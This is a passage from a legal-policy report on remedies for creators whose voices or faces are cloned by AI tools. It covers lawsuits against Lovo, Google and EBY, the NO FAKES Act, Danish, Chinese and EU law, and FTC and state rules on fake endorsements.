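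One part of the publicity ruling may not last. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, a legal commentary on the case, argues that New York's cases do not allow selling the product itself to count as use "for purposes of trade". On that reading, Lovo would be liable for demonstrating the clones in its marketing but not for offering them to subscribers, which causes much of the actors' loss. A company that never advertised with a creator's cloned voice might then owe her nothing in New York, even if thousands of its customers had used the clone.

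The courts may not decide the point in this case. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and Oetken paused the suit on 28 May 2026, before a hearing on another motion to dismiss due on 16 June. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo listed $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities. A company with nearly fourteen times as many assets as debts would not normally need to liquidate, so the liabilities figure probably leaves out whatever the actors might win. Lehrman and Sage also want to represent every actor whose voice Lovo used without permission, and Lovo has advertised that it built its software from thousands of voices. After the listed debts, and before the costs of the bankruptcy, about $227,000 would remain, or about $227 each if a thousand actors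 shared it.

### Greene v. Google

Lovo had told the actors' lawyers that it made the clones from their recordings. David Greene, who hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, has no such admission from Google. He says the male presenter in NotebookLM, a Google product that turns documents into podcast-style conversations, has his voice. He sued in a California state court on 23 January 2026, bringing claims under section 3344 and the common-law right, along with two related state claims.

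Some of Greene's evidence comes from listeners who noticed a resemblance on their own. In October 2024 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, published a review saying that one voice "sounded eerily like former 'Morning Edition' host David Greene", and other journalists contacted him. The complaint, Boies Schiller Flexner's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), also presents a passage from a travel-technology site as a comparison with Greene, but the passage mentions only the cadence of a "typical NPR explainer". That supports the view that Google wanted a public-radio style, which nobody owns.

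The other evidence comes from a voice-recognition firm that Greene consulted, which compared recordings of him with the NotebookLM voice. The scores were 53 to 60 per cent on a scale from minus 100 to 100, where the firm treats anything over 50 as relatively high. Other NPR hosts scored little or nothing, which makes it less likely that the software was picking up a shared house style. But the scores measure how similar two voices are, not the probability that they are the same. The scale and the threshold are the firm's own, and the firm was working for Greene's side. Even a perfect score could not show how Google made the voice. The firm's chief executive concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene, but an actor with a similar voice would produce the same result.

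Google says the voice comes from a professional actor it hired. This would not be a complete defence, since Ford's advertising agency also hired a singer, and lost because it had told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The dispute therefore depends on whether Google chose the actor because he sounded like Greene, or directed him to. If it did neither, the actor has as much right to earn a living from his voice as Greene does. The evidence would be in Google's casting notes and recording instructions, which Greene can demand only once the case reaches the stage where the parties exchange documents.

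So far the parties have argued over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in March, arguing that Greene was complaining about copied recordings and that copyright law overrode his state claims. If Google had succeeded, Greene would have been in a bad position, because copyright does not protect a voice. On 23 July, exactly six months after Greene filed the case, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Google's argument in *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026). He wrote that Greene's claims concerned what the product sounds like, not what Google had copied to make it. He sent the case back to state court without considering Google's separate argument that Greene has no valid claim.

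Breyer's distinction helps people whose voices or faces turn up in new synthetic material, but it is less useful to someone like Davis, because the person who copied her reused her actual video. The more a complaint is about the reuse of a recording, the more easily a defendant can call it a copyright claim.

Greene is also in a much better position to sue than most journalists. Millions of people know his voice, a reviewer recognised it unprompted, and a large law firm represents him. A local podcaster might have the same grievance but no listeners outside her town who could recognise her voice.

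### Tranchin v. EBY

The creator Molly Tranchin, who posts as FashionVeggie, accuses the underwear company EBY of turning her promotional video into a partially nude one. She sued in a federal court in California on 9 June 2026. She doesn't need a similarity score to show that the video depicts her, because EBY had hired her. The publicity question is how far her permission went. Section 3344 requires prior consent but not written consent, so EBY could argue that she agreed to the use of her image in its advertising and that this included editing. Under New York's rule, that argument would depend on what she signed.

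EBY also had access to her Instagram account through whitelisting, in which a creator lets a brand run ads from the creator's account. Her followers therefore saw the altered video as her own post, according to The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026). They had less reason to doubt it than Schuman's followers did, because it came from an account they followed.

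Publicity law is only a small part of Tranchin's case. Her other claims include breach of contract, copyright infringement, defamation and violation of California's statute on non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Some of these depend on facts that most copied creators lack. She had a contract to enforce and had supplied the original content, and the sexual-deepfake statute would not apply to a clothed advertisement. The suit is six months old, and the complaint gives only her side.

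### One claim against three defendants

Suppose a creator in California has 40,000 followers and charges $1,500 for a sponsored post. An advertisement falsely shows her recommending a sleep supplement and brings in $20,000, of which $6,000 is profit. Under section 3344, her claim is worth $7,500 (the lost fee plus the profit), plus any punitive damages. Suppose also that taking the case to judgment costs each side $40,000 in lawyers' fees.

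If the defendant is a known brand with money, the law favors the creator, provided she can show that the brand knew it was using a real person. The obstacle is cost. If she wins, the brand pays her fees and she keeps $7,500. If she loses, she pays both sides' fees, a total of $80,000. Even with a 70 per cent chance of winning, she would lose $18,750 on average, and she would need about a 91 per cent chance to break even. In a New York claim she would not risk having to pay the brand's fees, but she would pay her own $40,000 even if she won.

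By the same arithmetic, the brand has a 70 per cent chance of losing and can expect to pay about $61,000 on average if it fights, so it has good reason to settle for a few thousand dollars. A letter that cites section 3344 is therefore worth sending, provided the brand believes she might sue. The company that copied Lorre evidently didn't believe it, since it blocked her after her lawyers wrote. She could also bring a claim of this size in California's small claims court, where an individual can seek up to $12,500 and the parties appear without lawyers. That works best against a business with a presence in the state, and it is a poor way to get an advertisement taken down quickly.

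If the defendant is an insolvent start-up, she can win and still collect little. Her legal claim is harder if the start-up only supplied the generator and a customer made the ad, because the customer is then the more obvious user of her likeness, but collection is the main obstacle. A bankruptcy filing halts her suit, as it halted Lehrman's, and leaves her with a claim to a share of what the trustee raises by selling the company's assets. Any legal fees the start-up owes her become one more unpaid debt, so few lawyers would take the case in the hope of recovering them. She may do better to pursue whoever published the ad, because a bankruptcy usually protects only the company that filed. Oetken noted that Lovo's subscribers could be liable in their own right.

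An anonymous foreign account is the hardest target. The law is not much of an obstacle if the ad sells something to Americans. In the Lovo case, advertising online to a national audience that included New Yorkers was enough at the pleading stage. But the creator has to find out who runs the account. She can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to hand over its records, which may lead only to a disposable email address and a rented server. In New York, the one-year limit would probably run out while she looked. If she does get a name, the account holder can ignore the suit. She would then win by default, but she would have spent far more than $7,500 on a judgment that a court in the operator's country may decline to enforce.

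A claim against the platform that sold the advertising space may fail. Section 3344 exempts the owners of an advertising medium unless they knew that the use was unauthorised, and federal law shields platforms from many claims over what their users post. The company whose supplement appears in the ad is a better target, if it exists and was involved in the ad. If it says an affiliate acted without its knowledge, she needs to identify the affiliate.

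## Bills and laws that give everyone a right in their voice and face

State publicity law gives a copied creator a weak claim against the platform that carried the copy, and often no claim at all if the copy advertised nothing. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would address both problems by giving everyone a federal right over realistic computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance. Denmark has drafted a similar right, China has had one since 2021, and people in the European Union can use data protection law. None of these requires a creator to be famous, though some of the detailed rules work better for famous people.

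### What the NO FAKES Act would forbid

The bill's full title is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, which suggests its sponsors were first thinking of performers. It has appeared four times in about three years, most recently on 20 May 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee then replaced the whole text, so the relevant version is the committee's substitute of 24 June, the second of the two texts in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

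Under the substitute, a digital replica is a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers recordings in which the person never performed or appeared, as with Emily Schuman's weight-loss advertisement, and real recordings whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. The altered version of Ashley Hetherington's dating video should meet the second test. The copier could argue that only the mouth was newly created, but accepting that argument would leave the rule on altered recordings with very little to cover.

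The definition would probably not cover Paige Davis's face-swapped video. It would not protect Ali Palmer's monologues either, because it covers voices and faces but not words.

The bill would prohibit making an unauthorised replica available to the public, whether or not the uploader was selling anything, so it would cover political videos and smears that publicity law mostly misses. It has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but none of them applies to sexually explicit replicas. Making a replica and keeping it private would remain legal.

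An uploader is liable only if they knew that the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. A business that is not an online service also escapes liability if it removes the replica as soon as it can after learning of it. In a case like Arielle Lorre's, if Skaind's staff did not know that the woman in their ad was a real person, the brand could have run the ad until her lawyers wrote, then taken it down and owed her nothing under the bill.

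A creator could license her replica but not sell the right to it during her lifetime. A licence would need her signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and could last at most ten years. In a dispute like Molly Tranchin's, the underwear company would have to produce a signed licence whose description covered partial nudity.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thinks these limits are too weak. It argues that the bill could "undermine the rights of the people it is supposed to protect" because performers could license their likeness to a studio or record label, Complete Music Update (2026) reported. The worry applies at least as well to influencers. A brand could put a replica clause in its standard contract, and a creator without a lawyer might license their likeness for ten years to get one campaign. Videos made under the licence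 could also stay in use after it ended.

### Notice, counter-notice and subpoena

Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to intellectual-property claims, and the bill classifies the new right as intellectual property. A platform that ignored a valid notice could therefore be sued.

The creator would send the notice to an agent the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. She would sign it, name the person copied, say where the material is and give her contact details. She would also state that she believes in good faith that the replica is unauthorised and no exception applies. The bill does not require government identification, which Davis had to supply with her intellectual-property claim. The platform would then have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill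 sets no fixed deadline, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which allows 48 hours for intimate images.

A person who knowingly misrepresents the material in a notice would owe at least $25,000 for each notice, and failing to consider in good faith whether a video is parody would count as a knowing misrepresentation. A creator who reports dozens of videos would therefore be wise to write down why each one is not parody.

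The uploader can answer with a counter-notice, which the sponsors added in the 2026 version to protect free speech. It requires a handwritten signature made in person before a notary, an address and telephone number, a statement under penalty of perjury, and consent to the authority of a US federal court. The notary requirement would probably deter the operators of the Stolen Faces network, but also many anonymous satirists. US copyright law, by contrast, accepts an electronic signature on a counter-notice. Even after a valid counter-notice, the platform can leave the video down. If it wants to restore the video, it must wait at least 14 days, and it cannot do so if the creator sues.

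The bill would also help a creator find out who uploaded a replica of her. She would give the clerk of any federal district court her notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration that she will use the information only to protect her rights. If the papers are in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge considering the merits of her complaint, and the platform would have to hand over whatever identifying information it has. This is much cheaper than suing an unnamed defendant, but it would also make it easier to unmask an anonymous critic by describing the critic's video as a replica. The main deterrent is the penalty for false notices, which the critic would have to go to court to enforce.

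### Six reels from one clip

Andrei Jikh's face appeared in six reels with six different scripts. Under the bill, he would have to identify and locate each reel, though the text doesn't prevent him from listing all six in one notice. If a court treated each reel as a separate work, which seems likely given the different scripts, the minimum damages would depend on whom he sued.

| Defendant | Minimum for each work | Six reels |
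|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| A platform that has made a good-faith effort to follow the notice rules | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| A platform that has not | $5,000 for each showing or copy, up to $750,000 | Up to $4.5 million |

Jikh could instead claim his actual losses and the defendant's profits if they came to more than $30,000. But he can collect the $30,000 only if he finds the person who posted the reels and makes them pay, and nobody has identified that person. Having the reels removed would probably help him more than the damages would.

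The removal would not stop the account from posting new versions. A platform for user-uploaded material must also take down later uploads that match the digital fingerprint of a replica it has already removed. The platform chooses the type of fingerprint, which can be a cryptographic hash or something similar. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a different string. The platform could choose a method that tolerates small changes, but the definition requires near-certainty that the fingerprint will not match different material. A seventh reel with a seventh script would be different material, so Jikh would need to send another notice.

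The duty also does not cover identical copies that were already on the platform when the notice arrived, so he would have to find those himself.

Software using a looser fingerprint could in principle link Jikh's six reels by his hair and shoulders, but it would probably also match the original video on his own account.

The bill would considerably improve a creator's position in a suit over a single false advertisement. Under state law, the Californian in the earlier supplement ad example would lose $18,750 on average with a 70 per cent chance of winning. Under the bill, a company would owe her at least $25,000 plus her fees if she won. If she lost, she would pay only her own lawyer's $40,000, unless the court found that she had sued in bad faith. With the same 70 per cent chance, she would gain $5,500 on average, and she would need about a 62 per cent chance of winning to break even, instead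 of 91 per cent. If she sued an individual, she would still lose about $6,750 on average.

She would also have three years to sue from when she discovered or should have discovered the copy, whereas New York allows one year from publication.

### Coincidental resemblance

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee adopted an amendment limiting liability for replicas that happen to resemble people who are not famous. Under the final wording, the publisher of a replica has a defence if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person it resembles either lacks public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value.

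Only people with both recognition and commercial value, such as film stars, are safe from the defence. A local television reporter whose employer forbids endorsements is recognised, but a defendant could argue that her likeness has no commercial value. Clients paid for the voice actor Paul Lehrman's voice, but few listeners could have named him.

The defence is reasonable because generators produce so many invented faces that some will look like a real person by chance. It should fail whenever somebody fed the creator's own picture or recording into the tool, since the resemblance is then not accidental, but this is hard to prove. Comparison with the original footage exposed Hetherington's copy, but it would not work on a voice clone or a wholly new scene. The best evidence would be a record of what the user uploaded, and the bill does not require the makers of generators to keep one. Courts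 usually expect defendants to prove a defence of this kind, which would help Hetherington, but the bill does not settle whether they must.

### What the bill asks of generators

A company that supplies a tool would be liable for it only if the tool is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A voice-cloning service that accepts any recording is not aimed at a specific person, so it could operate without a consent check and not be liable for the replicas its customers publish.

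This rule protects celebrities better than other people, because an app might well advertise that it can imitate a particular pop star, but there is no market for one that imitates a particular court reporter. The rule might still cover a company like Lovo, because each of its ready-made clones copied one identifiable person.

The argument for the narrow rule is that general tools have many lawful uses, and their makers can't know what every customer is doing. That is a good reason not to hold a maker responsible for every copy, but a weaker one for treating companies that check for consent the same as those that don't. Exempting only makers with a working consent check would have given the rest a reason to build one.

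States might not be able to fill the gap. The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in "an expressive work", a term it does not define. It would leave in place laws on sexual or election-related replicas and claims that already existed on 2 January 2025, including those under California's section 3344 and New York's publicity statute. If a state passed a law in 2027 making generator companies liable for copies, that law might be preempted. A fake advertisement may not be an expressive work, which would leave states more room to regulate such advertisements. The sponsors' summary describes the effect more broadly, as preempting future state laws on digital replicas.

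### The argument over the bill

The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act present it as a law for everybody. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Senator Chris Coons said that nobody should have to worry about a stolen voice or likeness, whether they're "Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington". The National Association of Broadcasters backs the bill as protection for journalists and local radio hosts. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Association of Voice Actors also support it.

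YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI also support the bill, which would affect all three, perhaps partly because it limits their risk. Platforms avoid liability by removing replicas promptly, according to *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, from the RIAA, the record industry's trade body. OpenAI makes general-purpose tools, which the bill mostly exempts. Meta, which sold the space for the fake Schuman ad, is not on the sponsors' list of endorsers.

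For a creator without a lawyer, the strongest argument for the bill is its notice provision. When thousands of Davis's followers reported the face-swapped video, the platform could reject every report without penalty. Under the bill, a creator could send a single notice about a copy that met the bill's definition, and ignoring it would be expensive for the platform.

Critics worry that removal would become too easy. Senator Ted Cruz asked whether the bill might cover the AI images that President Trump shares or satire from sites like *The Onion*. Both would probably qualify for the exceptions in court, but few disputes would get there. A platform reviewer would decide, and the damages rules encourage removal. If a platform reasonably but wrongly decides that a video is not a digital replica, it owes only the creator's actual losses. The bill doesn't limit damages this way when a platform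 wrongly decides that a replica is parody, so removing the parody is safer.

The discount also hurts creators. A mid-profile creator's actual losses are often small, so a platform risks much less by wrongly rejecting her notice than by wrongly rejecting a film star's.

Journalists could be on either side of these disputes. A reporter who broadcasts a fake video of a politician to debunk it can rely on the news exception, but might still have to visit a notary and wait two weeks to get the report back online.

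The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, although three Republican members raised free-speech concerns, according to S&P Global (2026). On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the formal vote but lets any one senator block a bill. Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected but offered to work with Blackburn, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

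This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress. If NO FAKES passed, it would take effect 180 days later and would create liability only for conduct after enactment.

### Denmark, China and the European Union

| | Danish draft | China's Civil Code | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Still a draft on 1 June 2026 | In force since 2021 | In force since 2018 |
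| Who is covered | Everyone, including foreign nationals | Any natural person | People in the EU, and anyone whose data a company established there handles |
| What the creator does | Notifies the platform, or sues | Notifies the platform, or sues | Demands erasure, or complains to a regulator |
| Who must then act | The platform, or a court | The platform, or a court | The company that handles the data, or the regulator |

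Denmark's draft would amend its copyright law to forbid publishing a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice without their consent. The version in the Danish parliament's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret* (2025) covers all natural persons, so an American creator could use it against a copy shown in Denmark. The planned start date moved from 31 March 2026 to 1 July, and the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described it as a draft a month before the new date. It is unclear whether parliament passed it in time.

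The Danish approach relies on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. The notice must explain why the content is illegal (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), which is hard for a creator when no law clearly forbids the copy. Under the Danish draft, she could explain that the video imitates her and that she did not agree to it.

The Danish Ministry of Culture says platforms that ignored notices could face fines, but the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a copy could stay visible in other countries. The creator would have to sue to get compensation. The Swedish law firm Lindahl notes in *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* that the draft carries no criminal penalty.

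Like the American bill, the Danish draft makes an exception for satire and social criticism, but the exception does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The Danish think tank Justitia objected that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation, and the culture minister received a question about this objection in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*. The objection is fair, since satirists often attribute invented statements to politicians.

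China's Civil Code forbids people to make, use or publish someone's portrait without consent, subject to exceptions such as news reporting. It also forbids forging a portrait with information technology, and it extends the protection to voices. These rules apply even if the copier made no money. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied them in favour of a voice actor whose recordings a company had turned into a text-to-speech product, and awarded her 250,000 yuan (about 35,000 dollars). Like Lehrman, she earned her living from her voice without being a celebrity.

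China also gives toolmakers a duty that the NO FAKES Act lacks. Its rules on "deep synthesis" services, which mostly concern labelling, require a service that edits faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person being edited and get their consent. Users can click past the prompt, so it doesn't prove that they have consent. The rules took effect in January 2023, but the Chinese platform that cloned Olga Loiek still had no measures against unauthorised copying.

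The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats a recognisable face or voice as personal data. Outside purely private use, anyone who handles such data, including the uploader and the company that runs the generator, needs a legal ground. A person whose face or voice is copied can demand erasure, and the company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, she can complain to her national data protection authority without paying a lawyer or a court fee. The authority can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

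It is therefore the only one of these laws that lets a public body pursue the case for her. But the exemptions for journalism and art vary from country to country, authorities can take years to handle a complaint, and an anonymous uploader is as hard to find in Europe as anywhere else.

In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice extended the law's reach in a case against Russmedia, which runs a Romanian classifieds site. An anonymous user had posted an ad that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the site was itself responsible for the personal data in the ad. Before publishing an ad that contains sensitive data, such a site must check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent.

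Sensitive data includes information about health. An advertisement that appears to show a woman using a weight-loss drug arguably reveals something about her health, even if what it shows is false. If courts accept that reading, a platform would need to check that she had consented before running the ad in Europe.

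## Rules against false endorsements

Unlike likeness laws, which protect the person copied, consumer-protection law protects buyers. A fake endorsement can therefore break it whether the endorser is a film star, a blogger or somebody who doesn't exist. But in the United States a copied creator cannot enforce the main federal rules herself, and any money recovered under them goes to buyers or the government.

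Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC, which enforces the ban, does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to mislead anyone or that viewers recognised the endorser. Viewers who did not recognise Emily Schuman in the fake advertisement would do little to support a Lanham Act claim, but the advertisement could still mislead them into thinking that a real woman had taken the drug and liked it.

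### The FTC's guides and rules

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2024), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies section 5 to endorsements. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and an advertiser may not reword it in a way that distorts that opinion. The Guides are interpretations and do not have the force of law, so the FTC must prove deception in each case.

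The FTC issued two binding rules in 2024. The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* bans fake reviews and testimonials, and the *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* bans posing as an official body or a company.

| | Endorsement Guides | Testimonials rule | Impersonation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Endorsements that misstate the endorser's opinion or experience | Testimonials that misstate whether the person exists, used the product or had the experience described | Posing as a government body, a business or its staff, or falsely claiming its endorsement |
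| Must the advertiser have known? | No | Not if it created the testimonial; if it only spread one, it must have known or had reason to know | No |
| Civil penalty | Normally none | Up to $53,088 per violation | Up to $53,088 per violation |

The FTC can't normally get civil penalties for ordinary deceptive advertising, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes, but it can for violations of a rule. Even then, the company must have known that its conduct was unlawful, or be in a position where a court will assume it knew. The maximum penalty would usually have risen with inflation in January 2026, but the White House budget office (OMB) lacked price data for October 2025 and canceled the increase in its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

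The testimonials rule distinguishes celebrities, whom it calls "well-known" individuals, from consumers, but it bans the same false statements in both kinds of testimonial. If a mid-profile creator is not well known enough to count as a celebrity, an advertisement that shows her using a product would usually count as a consumer testimonial.

The testimonials rule also weakens an excuse that may work under likeness law, such as Skaind's claim that its staff had not realised Arielle Lorre was a real person. If the woman in an advertisement talks as a satisfied customer, the excuse is close to an admission that the company broke the rule, because staff who believed she was invented knew that she had never tried the product.

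The ban on creating or selling fake testimonials is not limited to a business's own products, so it also covers an agency that makes them for clients. In principle, it could extend to a service that sells finished testimonial videos presented by avatars. The maker of a general-purpose generator would argue that its customer created the testimonial, and the rule's text does not mention generators.

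The impersonation rule offers most creators less protection. The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* defines a business as a company or other entity that provides goods or services, a definition that does not mention individuals. It does count employees and agents among a business's officers, so a fake video of a television journalist selling investments might break the rule if it presents the journalist as the broadcaster's employee. A freelance reporter or an influencer without a company could not make that argument.

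### What happened to the 2024 proposal

In March 2024 the FTC proposed banning the impersonation of individuals and making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. Its press release gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text. The proposal would have applied to the makers of AI generators more directly than any of the FTC's other rules.

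In December 2024, the FTC said it would not go ahead with the part about suppliers "at this time" (Federal Register, 2024). Trade groups and investors had argued that it would force companies to police how customers used their products, which would be expensive and discourage new tools. The Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, added that a supplier had to pass on a false statement itself to be liable, and that none of the incidents the FTC had collected showed this. The FTC considered supplying the means of deception already illegal under section 5.

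The objection that suppliers would have to police their customers is reasonable for a tool with millions of users. It is much weaker once a creator has told a voice-cloning company that a customer is selling supplements in her voice, because the company no longer has to search for the misuse. A rule covering only suppliers that had received a specific complaint would have answered much of the objection.

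The ban on impersonating individuals was less controversial. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, strongly supported it, and so did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Software & Information Industry Association, both of which had objected to the part about suppliers. The FTC held a hearing on the ban on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration.

The FTC has not adopted its proposal on impersonation of individuals. In mid-2026 the impersonation rule still consisted of definitions, a section on government and a section on businesses, according to Counsel Stack's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the rule among current rulemakings but does not specify the planned change. The proposal therefore looks dormant, though the FTC may not have formally withdrawn it.

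In September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering updating the rule to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. Its notice stated that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk" of scam advertising, according to Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them*. The notice covers scams that impersonate governments and businesses, so a rule on those lines could make Meta responsible for advertisements that impersonate a bank but not for those that impersonate Schuman.

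### Who can enforce the federal rules

Only the government can sue under the FTC Act. A creator can report a fake advertisement to the FTC, but the agency does not resolve individual complaints, and she cannot make it open a case. If the agency wins a case, the penalty goes to the US Treasury and any refunds go to buyers. In the earlier example of a false supplement advertisement that brought in $20,000, one maximum penalty would be more than two and a half times the revenue, and the creator would receive none of the penalty.

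The FTC's current leadership prefers enforcing existing law to writing new rules. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes the agency as "a cop on the beat for our markets, not to make the rules". New protection for individuals is therefore less likely, but the agency could still sue over fake testimonials under existing rules.

It is unclear whether the FTC brought any case over an AI-made endorser in 2025 or 2026. Its better-known AI cases of 2025 were about claims companies made about their own products. Workado had exaggerated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text, and the FTC accused Air AI of misleading buyers about how much they could earn with its sales software. In July 2025 the FTC also settled with NextMed, which sold weight-loss programmes based on GLP-1 drugs, over misleading prices and fake reviews. Schuman's advertisement was in the same market,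 but the NextMed case was not about AI copies.

The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template dated 22 December, threatens companies with penalties under the testimonials rule. Its example of a violation is a company that paid employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family. On the same date, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that had generated detailed customer reviews for its users. The agency concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The two actions suggest that the FTC is more willing to pursue a business that uses fake testimonials than the maker of a tool that generates them.

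A creator can still make some use of the testimonials rule by writing to the brand. If the brand's agency or affiliate made the fake, the brand is liable only if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false, and her letter removes most of the doubt about that. She can also point out that the possible penalty is much larger than her own claim, although a brand that doesn't expect the FTC to act may ignore this.

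### State law and New York's disclosure rule

Every US state has a consumer-protection statute, and most let individuals sue. The statutes mainly help buyers. A New Yorker who bought a supplement because of a fake endorsement can recover the loss or a small fixed sum. The copied creator has usually bought nothing, and after the Lovo ruling she probably can't use New York's statutes against a company that only puts her in an advertisement.

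California's unfair competition law lets anyone who has lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another law, and some courts have accepted a breach of the FTC Act as the other law. A creator who lost a sponsorship because of a fake advertisement could ask a court to stop the advertisement on that basis. She could not get damages, because the statute would only let her recover money the advertiser took from her, and its money came from buyers.

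State attorneys general can also bring cases, so a creator can complain to one if the FTC ignores her. Like the FTC, though, they choose their cases, and she has no right to make them act.

Since June 2026, New York has also required anyone who produces an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. The term covers a computer-made figure that seems to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a human performer's words.

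The definition excludes the people whom copiers imitate, so the law requires a label on an AI-generated presenter who resembles no real person but not on a recognisable fake of Schuman. The choice makes sense because the legislature was responding to actors' fears of losing work to artificial performers, and the state's publicity statute already covers identifiable people. But a copied person must rely on a lawsuit, while the state can enforce the labelling requirement.

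### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law bans misleading commercial practices, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. Like the FTC, the authority chooses its own cases.

A creator would probably get a quicker answer from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded body that takes complaints free of charge. Its code requires advertisers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine and, with some exceptions, to have the endorser's permission. A creator could therefore complain that she gave no permission, without showing that buyers were deceived. The ASA can tell the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement, but it cannot award her compensation or fine anyone. It also has little power over an anonymous foreign seller.

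The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false consumer endorsements, so an authority does not need to prove that a particular endorsement affected buyers' decisions. The directive gives misled consumers a right to compensation or other remedies, but not the creator whose likeness was copied. However, each country must give people or organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, some way to challenge unfair advertising. In Germany, consumer associations often do this in court, and a creator would pay nothing if one took up her case.

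From August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires a business that publishes a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or things and would falsely appear authentic. The rule is nearly the reverse of New York's, because it clearly covers a copy of Schuman but may not cover an invented presenter in an invented room.

### Three advertisements

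One advertisement might use a lip-sync edit of a creator to sell a supplement, another might alter footage of a creator the brand hired, and a third might use an invented presenter who resembles no real person.

| | Lip-synced creator | Altered footage of a hired creator | Invented presenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC testimonials rule | Covers the seller if it made the video, or knew or should have known it was false | Covers the brand if the edit changes her experience of the product | Covers the seller if the presenter poses as a customer |
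| New York disclosure law | Does not apply | Does not normally apply | Requires a label |
| UK and EU advertising rules | Apply | Apply if the edit misleads buyers | Apply if the presenter poses as a customer |
| EU deepfake label | Required | Required if the result is a deepfake | Doubtful |
| What the copied person gets | No money | No money, but probably a contract claim | Nobody was copied |

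The supplement advertisement is the easiest to condemn. The creator never used the product, so the testimonial misstates her experience, even if the seller adds an "AI-generated" label. Creators do license avatars of themselves, so viewers could read the label and still believe she had approved the message. The main difficulty is finding the seller. If an affiliate made the video, the affiliate and the seller could both be liable, but the testimonials rule does not cover the company that sold the advertising space, because the product is not its own. If the seller is an anonymous foreign account, the FTC has better tools for tracing it than the creator does, but one advertisement impersonating one blogger is unlikely to be worth the agency's effort.

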